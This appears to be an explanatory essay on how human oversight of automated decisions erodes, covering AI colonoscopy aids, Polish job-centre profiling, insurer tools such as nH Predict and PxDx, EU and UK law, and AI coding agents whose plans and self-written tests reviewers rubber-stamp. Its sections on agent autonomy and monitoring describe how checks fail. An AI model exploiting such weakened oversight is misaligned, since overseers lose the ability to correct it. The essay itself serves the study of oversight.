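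Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, matched 4,712 patients at one Japanese center and found no decline in adenoma detection without AI over three years. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without AI had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those using it, and suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The matching makes the possibility worth investigating, but the study did not assign patients at random.

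### When deferring is the right decision

AI improves detection in colonoscopy overall. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, where AI helped doctors at every skill level. The gain is smaller where doctors are already very good. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomized trial, AI didn't significantly raise the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, and the additional adenomas were mostly tiny. On some other diagnostic tasks, AI alone matches or beats specialists.

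Better tools make overruling harder to justify. Take a diagnosis with two possible answers, a doctor who is right with probability d and a tool that is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, they disagree in this share of cases:

a(1 − d) + d(1 − a)

When a doctor and an AI tool disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, how often the doctor is right depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time, the tool is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 260 times, and she is right in 180 of them. If the tool is right 98% of the time, they disagree 116 times and she is right in only 18. With this more accurate tool, 100 patients would get a wrong diagnosis if she always kept to her own view, and 20 would if she always deferred.

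She can do even better by examining the disagreements, as Urbanside's chest radiologists did. If she correctly overrules the tool in 9 of the 18 cases and wrongly overrules it in 5 of the other 98, the errors fall from 20 to 16. But examining disagreements takes time and skill, and a hospital that reviews her 14 overrides will find that 5 harmed patients. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the AI researcher Allan Tucker points out that a doctor who wrongly overrules AI has to defend that decision, so agreeing can feel safer.

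Now suppose she defers, gets less practice and drops from 90% to 80% accuracy. Deferring becomes even more sensible, since she is now right in only 16 of 212 disagreements. Her patients are no worse off, because she follows the tool and it still makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, so neither she nor the hospital has much reason to notice that her skill has declined.

It matters when the tool fails. Perhaps the hospital buys a new scanner whose images confuse the software, and the tool's accuracy falls from 98% to 70%. A doctor who always defers now passes on 300 wrong diagnoses in 1,000. A rise in disagreements could warn her, but how clear the warning is depends on her own accuracy:

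| Doctor's own accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 | 340 |
| 80% | 212 | 380 |
| 60% | 404 | 460 |
| Makes no reading of her own | 0 | 0 |

When the tool's accuracy falls, the rate of disagreement rises by 2d − 1 times the size of the fall, where d is the doctor's own accuracy. A doctor who is right 90% of the time sees disagreements almost triple, while one who is right 60% of the time sees them rise by about a seventh, which she could easily put down to an unusual month. Each decision to defer may have been correct given what she knew that day, but together those decisions took away her means of discovering that deferring had become dangerous.

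The calculation probably overstates how well doctors monitor AI, because it assumes they judge independently. *Does AI crowd out context*, a study of radiologists, found that they made less use of a patient's clinical history when they also saw an AI prediction, even though that history might show them that the AI had misread the image. Some of this is rational, since history should count for less when the image is more informative, but the drop was about 2.6 times what that would justify. The radiologists kept working actively, but their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

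Hospitals could also discover failures from patients' outcomes, without relying on doctors' skill, though this works better for some errors than others. A laboratory can find that a growth a doctor removed was harmless, but a growth that both the doctor and the AI missed never reaches the laboratory. It may be discovered only years later, after it has become cancer.

### Ways to keep the check

The simplest safeguard is for doctors to record their own reading before seeing the tool's, and Urbanside's radiologists already formed their judgments in that order. A written record would also let a hospital see whether a doctor's unaided readings were getting worse. But the first reading must be careful. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment with mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. A breast radiologist with under three minutes per patient might enter a hasty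 first answer because she knows a second will follow.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They think losing practice at a task isn't harmful in itself, since doctors can turn their attention to other parts of the examination, but becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs if the tool breaks down or gives misleading results. Tests with planted errors could check those skills directly.

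If the figures from the 44 trials hold, a clinic that switches the AI off one day in ten will find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Practicing on stored images avoids this loss, but doctors don't get to practice handling the camera. It's also uncertain how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days, and if their decline was real, those days didn't prevent it. Rotating doctors through longer periods without AI might work better, since the Norwegian doctors performed about as well after its removal as before. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

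A second AI system could do some of the monitoring. If two tools are each right 98% of the time and err independently, they disagree in about 39 of 1,000 cases. If one of them drops to 70%, they disagree in about 308, which is a much clearer warning than a doctor who is right 90% of the time would get. But tools trained on similar data may fail on the same images, in which case the number of disagreements may hardly change. A doctor who can still read the images can settle the disagreements case by case. Without such a doctor, the hospital needs a rule for which tool to follow, and whoever writes that rule gains the real authority over those diagnoses.

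## Officials and doctors who sign what a system recommends

Urbanside's radiologists could overrule their AI tools and often did. Clerks in Polish job centers and doctors at American health insurers could also refuse a system's recommendation, but the available figures and staff accounts suggest they seldom did. These systems date from the 2010s, and none was a language model.

### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

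In 2014, Poland's labor ministry introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Until then, the law had listed priority groups, such as the long-term unemployed, and local job centers chose among their members. Just before the reform, these groups covered about 90% of the unemployed. In 2011, fewer than 13% had received any training, subsidized work or similar support, so staff had wide discretion over who got help. The ministry thought they used it arbitrarily and inconsistently from town to town.

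*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes the new procedure, which used a questionnaire with 24 questions. The software answered eight from data on file, such as age, education and length of unemployment. A clerk asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked predefined answers. Each answer or combination of answers earned 0 to 8 points, and more points meant poorer prospects. The software added the points into two scores, one for "distance from the labor market" and one for readiness to work, weighted them, and compared the result with fixed cutoffs to recommend a profile.

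| Profile | Supposed employment potential | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | Job placement and a few other services, such as grants for starting a business |
| II | Average | The widest range of programs |
| III | Lowest | Special programs that job centers rarely ran |

About a third of the unemployed ended up in profile III, which in practice meant almost no help. They had no appeal procedure, and the ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire so that people couldn't tailor their answers. One person told the researchers that the clerk had simply started asking questions. This person didn't know what the profiles were or which one the clerk had assigned.

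The clerk had the formal right to change the profile. By the ministry's count in 2015, 49.3% of clerks had done so at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. At that rate, a clerk responsible for 234 unemployed people, the average in 2014, would have changed one or two of their profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska later put the share of corrections below 4%.

### Why clerks seldom changed a profile

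A clerk could accept the recommended profile and move on to the next person, but rejecting it meant taking the time to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change.

Clerks had little time for each interview. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Some clerks skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. Clerks often worked in shared offices, where people had little privacy to talk about illness or debt.

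Clerks could also influence the result without openly correcting it. The list of reasons why a person might struggle to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, so clerks had to choose something else. For a homeless person, one clerk ticked "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, or "lack of job-seeking skills" if it seemed to be hygiene. Clerks also said they made sure that such a person ended up in profile III, whatever the automatic score. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), the same researchers give these workarounds as one reason clerks openly corrected so few results, along with ministry policy and the way job centers organized the work.

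The 0.58% figure therefore understates how much the clerks decided. If a clerk chose the answers to get a particular profile, the clerk made the decision, even though the record shows that the clerk accepted the computer's profile. HIIG reported in 2018 that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

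Where clerks read out the questions and accepted the result, real authority went to the people who had set the points and cutoffs. They were mostly ministry officials, helped by staff from eight job centers. Late in the process, they brought in a statistician to tune the formula so that 20% of people would land in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed.

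Local governments had run the job centers since 2000, and the ministry could not tell them whom to help. The profiling program increased the ministry's power by letting it influence those choices without taking back formal authority. Uniform treatment would have been a reasonable goal if the formula had been sound, but *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that it failed basic methodological standards. The data were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

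The ministry kept the scoring secret until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on a complaint from the national ombudsman. It unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister specify by regulation which personal data to use, because parliament had to do that in a statute, but it upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. The Tribunal did not need to decide whether the clerks were really making the decisions. The ruling gave the government 12 months to act. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* records that profiling had become a routine procedure by the time Poland abolished it in June 2019.

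### A discharge date and a 1% target

American insurers gave doctors the final say over a system's prediction, but one company, NaviHealth, judged the staff who advised those doctors by how closely they followed it. NaviHealth manages nursing home care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought NaviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the company for the health news site STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

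NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with others in a database of six million patients. A case manager enters details such as the diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, and the tool estimates how long the patient will stay and sets a target discharge date. The case manager then gathers the medical records and recommends more care or an end to payment. A doctor employed as a medical reviewer makes the final decision.

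The tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when, according to medical notes, she couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a federal judge found that the decision had been "at best, speculative" and that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

In 2022, NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days predicted. In 2023 it tightened this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so one patient could stay longer than predicted if others left early.

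That still left case managers very little room for longer stays. One had 27 patients and had just received a prediction of 17 days for a man in his eighties. If all 27 had that prediction, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% margin would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. A nursing home association told the Senate about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days after the predicted discharge. One such patient would put the case manager 3.5% over the predicted total, which would miss even the looser 2022 target.

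The 2023 document also stated that the 1% included "short stays", in which patients go home early or quickly return to the hospital. If these count toward the total, another patient who relapsed and returned to the hospital after five days instead of staying 17 would count as a saving of 12 days. The group would then be only four days over, or 0.9%, which would put the case manager back under the limit.

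Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers pressed them to meet the predicted dates and asked what had gone wrong when patients stayed longer. NaviHealth fired Amber Lynch, a case manager, in 2023, and she said the reasons included missing the length-of-stay target and falling behind on paperwork. Staff also said some doctors rejected their requests for more time. In internal messages from 2021, employees complained that one reviewer kept overturning recommendations to continue care, and a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

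UnitedHealth denies that it used the tool this way. It told STAT that medical directors make adverse decisions according to Medicare's coverage criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal". A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and didn't apply to the care of individual patients. A senior manager said the company was unaware of the complaint about the reviewer. NaviHealth also told KFF Health News that its length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only".

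The internal documents show that the targets existed, and the spokesperson didn't dispute this. The targets' effect on actual denials is less certain. Ross and Herman rely on a few former employees, and one internal presentation showed case managers exceeding the 1% limit in the summer of 2023, so some patients stayed longer than predicted. Several former employees also found the tool useful and objected only to how managers applied it. Patients often prefer to recover at home, and nursing homes had at times kept people longer than necessary because Medicare paid for it.

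Even predictions that are accurate on average are too short for many patients. NaviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of how well its predictions matched patients' outcomes. A case manager who thought a prediction was wrong would have had to dispute a number whose accuracy nobody outside the company could check.

### What the courts have and haven't decided

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*), alleging that the company used the AI tool nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum replied that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions and that the suit has no merit (Ars Technica, *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care*, 2023).

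The "90% error rate" in that headline comes from the complaint and refers only to denials that patients appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that, according to the plaintiffs, patients won about 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If those figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals, and patients would win about 180 of them. The other 99,800 denials might include many more mistakes, but one can't assume that 90% of them were wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

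Potter, a critic of the industry, also reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, which reversed more than 300,000 refusals, or roughly one in ten. The true error rate is probably higher, because most people never challenged a refusal. These figures cover many kinds of care, so we can't infer anything specific about nH Predict from them.

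The Minnesota court dismissed several of the Lokken claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over state law. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance plans, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) explains that this question gives the plaintiffs access to internal records because the plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on the tool. These include any that show whether the company designed it to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

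The case has moved slowly since then. In May the court reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients. UnitedHealth later asked to add the defense that the suit amounts to a challenge to rates it had filed with regulators. The families argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, that the request came over a year too late. When Potter reviewed the litigation in late September 2026, this suit was still pending, and so were suits against Humana over the same tool and Cigna over a different system. No court had yet found that nH Predict, rather than a doctor, had made the decisions.

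### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the treatment on a bill is on the insurer's list of accepted treatments for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can reject it. The news organization ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 rejections at a time.

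At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending even one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours, which Cigna could not have managed without employing many more doctors or refusing far fewer claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. Patients can still be left with the bill, though. Cigna argues more persuasively that a doctor may have little to add if the only question is whether a billing code appears on a list. But in that case, the people who wrote the list decided the claim, and the doctor signs mainly because the rules require it. The lawsuit alleges that this process violated Cigna's obligations to its customers, which the court has not yet decided.

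Since these reports, lawmakers have tried to protect the doctor's role. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary and requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make that decision. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 goes further by requiring the doctor to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. These laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which the federal government regulates. A federal rule in force since 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow Medicare's coverage criteria, and the agency that runs Medicare has told them that an algorithm may assist but each decision must be based on the patient's own circumstances.

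NaviHealth and Cigna already had doctors make the final decision, so a law that requires only this would leave their procedures much as they were. Arizona's wording addresses the problem more directly, but a regulator would still have to find out what a doctor did in the time available. The law also sets no minimum time and doesn't forbid targets.

### How advice becomes a rule

The Polish clerks had to explain a decision only if they disagreed with the program. A simple calculation shows how much such a duty can matter. Suppose a clerk thinks there is a probability q that the recommended profile is wrong. Changing a wrong profile is worth v to the clerk, perhaps because it helps someone, and changing a correct one does equal harm. Justifying a change costs c in time and worry. The clerk will change the profile only if

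qv − (1 − q)v > c

which means that q has to be greater than

(1 + c/v) / 2

If disagreeing adds no burden, the clerk changes any profile that is more likely wrong than right. If the burden is 60% as large as the benefit of a correction, the clerk must be more than 80% sure that the program is wrong. If the burden equals or exceeds the benefit, the clerk never changes a profile, even when certain that the program is wrong.

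If ten people's profiles each have a 70% chance of being wrong, changing all ten would leave about three errors, while accepting them all would leave about seven. A clerk who must be 80% sure that a profile is wrong before changing it would accept all ten. Every clerk in the country could act this way without believing that the program's judgment was better than their own.

Requiring clerks to justify changes discourages them from helping friends or punishing people they dislike. But a clerk can also do harm by accepting a wrong profile. If clerks had to give a reason either way, accepting a profile would take effort too, and they would again change any profile that seemed more likely wrong than right. However, they might paste the same sentence into every file, and the extra writing could leave even less time for the interview.

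Short reviews make the problem worse because reviewers need time to become sure. A clerk may suspect after four minutes that a profile is wrong but need another 15 minutes to be 80% sure. A Cigna doctor with one second per claim is unlikely to suspect anything. Neither has investigated the case in Aghion and Tirole's sense, so both end up following the recommendation.

A target works differently, because it can penalize someone who has investigated and is sure. Lynch and her colleagues often knew their patients well and could see that they needed more time. A target for average length of stay penalizes extra days whether or not the patient needs them, whereas a target for decisions that survive an appeal would penalize unjustified refusals. NaviHealth's target formally applied only to case managers, but it also affected the doctors. A case manager who expects trouble for requesting more days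 will request them less often, so the doctor sees fewer cases in which anyone has argued for a longer stay.

People can follow a system's recommendations without having blind faith in computers. Polish clerks were critical of the program, and NaviHealth's staff complained about the predictions, so training either group to be more skeptical of automated advice would have done little.

### When a score counts as the decision

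European law had to address similar cases, in which the person who signs a decision doesn't determine the result. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law. On a narrow reading, an organization could avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

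The EU Court of Justice rejected one version of that argument in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that it had made no decision, since the lender decided whether to grant the loan. But the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so if SCHUFA was right, neither company could be made to explain the refusal.

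The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The ruling is therefore based on what actually settles the outcome rather than on who nominally decides, which is close to the distinction between formal and real authority. It would be easy to apply the ruling to the German bank's consultants, who couldn't change a refusal.

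The court didn't specify how strong the reliance must be. Poland's profiling shows why reliance can be difficult to judge. By the ministry's first count, clerks accepted more than 99% of profiles, but some had picked the answers to get the profile they wanted. A judge who looked only at the acceptance rate would treat them the same as clerks who let the computer decide.

Organizations can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, but only if the involvement is genuine. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), cites EU guidelines under which an organization can't avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". Under those guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. By this standard, a doctor who approves claims in batches without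 opening the files isn't meaningfully involved, even if the doctor has the formal authority to change the decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act says that high-risk systems should be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These conditions mostly concern the system and its users, so a system could meet them and still be used in an office that allows only four minutes per case.

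The UK has kept a similar test but attached different consequences to it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and organizations have to consider how far they relied on profiling. Ministers may define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The act allows many more solely automated decisions than the GDPR does, as long as people can learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An organization in Britain therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided, but the people affected depend more on a later review.

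### Whether required oversight helps

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies from around the world and finds that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people are mostly unable to do this. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and by letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its errors because someone else formally made the decision.

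The Polish case supports much of this. Clerks had the right to change a profile, which made the program look like an aid to human judgment, but the interview times and the on-screen warning discouraged them from doing so. UnitedHealth's defense also relies on the role of its medical directors, but the court has not yet decided whether that role was real.

Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could go ahead. For example, a job center might have to test whether clerks with five minutes per interview notice errors that researchers deliberately put in profiles.

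*How Context Matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish program, gives reason for a little more optimism. It notes that earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limits, and finds that oversight also depended on policy, the organization, professional norms and the technology itself. A ministry can't easily change how human attention works, but it can remove a warning or allow more time. Urbanside's chest radiologists checked their tool's results well when they had detailed images and thought the extra time worthwhile. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for keeping human oversight but continually assessing whether it works, because ineffective oversight can leave people worse off.

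These positions are compatible in principle, since Green's test would show whether better conditions help. It is harder to know whether an institution will pay for those conditions. Poland's ministry and NaviHealth's customers had little reason to give staff more time to disagree, since the ministry wanted uniform results and the customers saved money when patients left sooner.

Poland's parliament approved profiling, but the bill didn't contain the formula, and the ministry changed the proportions after the law passed. To be effective, democratic approval would have to cover the cutoffs and every later change to them, which is a lot to ask of a legislature. Such approval also wouldn't apply to private insurers.

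Keeping people involved can also help expose and challenge a system's decisions, even where those people have little power to change them. NaviHealth's case managers could not stop many of the denials they objected to, but they complained in writing, kept documents and talked to reporters. Much of what the public knows about the targets comes from these case managers. The Lokken families have a case largely because UnitedHealth's plans promised that clinicians would decide. They could not make that claim if the plans had said that software would set the end date.

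## Software teams that direct and approve AI agents

The Polish clerk had to accept a profile, and the Cigna doctor had to submit a rejection, before the decision took effect, even if they gave it little thought. But an AI agent uses tools to carry out a task with many steps under limited human direction, so it may finish the work before anyone has looked at it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, no project goes ahead if neither the manager nor the subordinate knows enough. An agent that doesn't need approval for each step goes ahead even then, unless someone notices a problem in time to stop it. Software teams show how this works in practice, because people can step in at several points in their routine.

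### One change from request to release

In an invented example, a product manager at a company that sells concert tickets writes this specification: "Let customers cancel an order and get their money back." It doesn't mention the $6 booking fee on a $50 ticket.

The agent searches the existing code, finds that the company keeps the fee when a customer exchanges a ticket, and plans to keep it here too. The plan has 20 points, and the fee is the fourteenth. An engineer skims the plan and approves it. The agent writes the code and a test that checks whether a customer who paid $56 gets $50 back. The test passes because the agent based it on the same assumption as the code. A second engineer reviews the 900 changed lines, sees that every test has passed, and approves the change. The release manager then ships it.

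| Step | Who could still get the fee refunded | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Product manager | Four more words |
| Plan | First engineer | Reading as far as point 14 and asking |
| Code | First engineer | Watching, and interrupting the agent |
| Tests | Anyone who reads them | Wondering whether $50 is the right answer |
| Review | Second engineer | Sending back finished work |
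| Release | Release manager | Holding up a change that others approved |
| After release | Product manager | A new change, and repaying customers |

Four people signed off on the change or could have altered it, and none of them formed a view about the fee. The agent's output determined the fee, as did, to a lesser extent, whoever wrote the exchange rule years earlier. The product manager did decide that customers could cancel, and a different decision would have changed everything that followed.

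A human programmer might have made the same choice just as quietly. Programmers have always settled details that nobody specified, because a specification that covered all of them would be nearly as long as the program. But tests were a somewhat better check when a different person wrote them. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani describes verification as shifting from the engineer toward evidence that the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. This evidence can help show whether the program does what the agent planned, but it can't show that the plan was wrong about the fee.

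### What the 90% figure measures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more numbers about this kind of work than most companies. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, the figure in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the amended filing also shows that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

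The first figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. Claude's share would rise whether an engineer dictates every function or types only "add cancellations" and leaves the other decisions to Claude.

The second figure matters more for authority because higher volume leaves reviewers less time for each line. Suppose an engineer contributed 200 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague spent an hour reading them, or 18 seconds a line. At 45 times the volume, the colleague would need 45 hours to read each day's 9,000 lines at the same pace. An hour would allow 0.4 seconds a line. Like the manager whose department grew from 20 files to 100, the reviewer would carefully examine only a small share of the work.

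More lines of code don't necessarily mean more decisions, though. Much of the extra code may be tests or routine changes that need little thought, and a reviewer can concentrate on the parts that handle payments or passwords. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned against reading too much into the volume of code. As the website Tokenfeed summarizes it, the company thought that an eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. A survey of 130 employees put the gain at about four times, and the company believed even that was somewhat high.

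Staff surveys are weak evidence on this question. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

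### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic tried a more direct measure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people can oversee agents, and where computing power goes. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

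The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic defined "led" using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At the level just below AL5, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. No measured work had reached AL5, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above.

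To produce the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

So the company's own models both gathered the evidence and graded it. A separate judge protects against careless mistakes by the first model, but two versions of Claude may misread the same record in the same way. Claude's part could look too large, because an agent leaves a full transcript of its work while a researcher's decisive idea may have come up in a corridor and never reached Slack. It could also look too small if a model credits people with directing work they only approved. The simplest check would be to have people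 who know the projects rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, because a constant bias would affect both months. It may still exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If a large group of tasks needed a person for one awkward step, and a better model could do that step, the whole group could move up a level at once.

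The scale also describes the AI's part in the work more closely than the supervisor's. *From Tool to Agent* mentions an alternative by Feng and colleagues, who define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Someone studying authority would also want to ask what a supervisor of AI-led work looked at and what they could have changed. Under Anthropic's definition, Claude could be leading a quarter of the work whether people were still deciding every important question or hardly any.

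Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the direction of research. It compared Claude's proposed next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a score of 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test used only difficult points, the scores are weak evidence about ordinary ones. But a researcher who learns that the model's suggestion is usually as good as her own has less reason to work out her own first, as Aghion and Tirole's formula predicts.

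Outsiders have had limited success in checking all this. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations to monitor measures like these. METR has already done one assessment with a high level of access, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic let METR disclose the redactions and the reason for them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to read it.

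### Approving less and interrupting more

Better evidence about everyday control comes from records of how people use agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, draws partly on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A later Anthropic study reported that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among those with 750 or more. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, they did so in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

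The company thinks people's attention moves to the exceptions. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. Once she lets the agent run, she steps in by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks, where one would want them to. Reading fewer routine requests could even improve control, if it leaves more time for the risky ones.

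The same figures also fit a loss of control. Unlike an approval, an interruption comes after the action has started, so the user has to be watching and recognize the problem quickly. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 turns. A user who interrupts 90 times has a 9% interruption rate whether she catches 90 mistakes or catches only 30 and stops the agent needlessly 60 times. In the second case, 70 mistakes stay in the code.

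Telling the two readings apart requires knowing what people missed. A drop in interventions doesn't settle the question either. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's copy of Anthropic's study, reports that interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have been trusting the agent too much, or the agent may have been making fewer mistakes. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so experience may not explain the difference between beginners and veterans.

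The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

Engineers at a company can stop approving each step of an agent's work without anyone deciding that they should. If one engineer changes an approval setting in March and another does so in May, by summer the written procedure may describe a check that half the team no longer performs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can treat an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision instead of an inevitable result of greater capability. An employer could also choose these settings deliberately, for example by requiring approval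 for anything that affects what customers pay.

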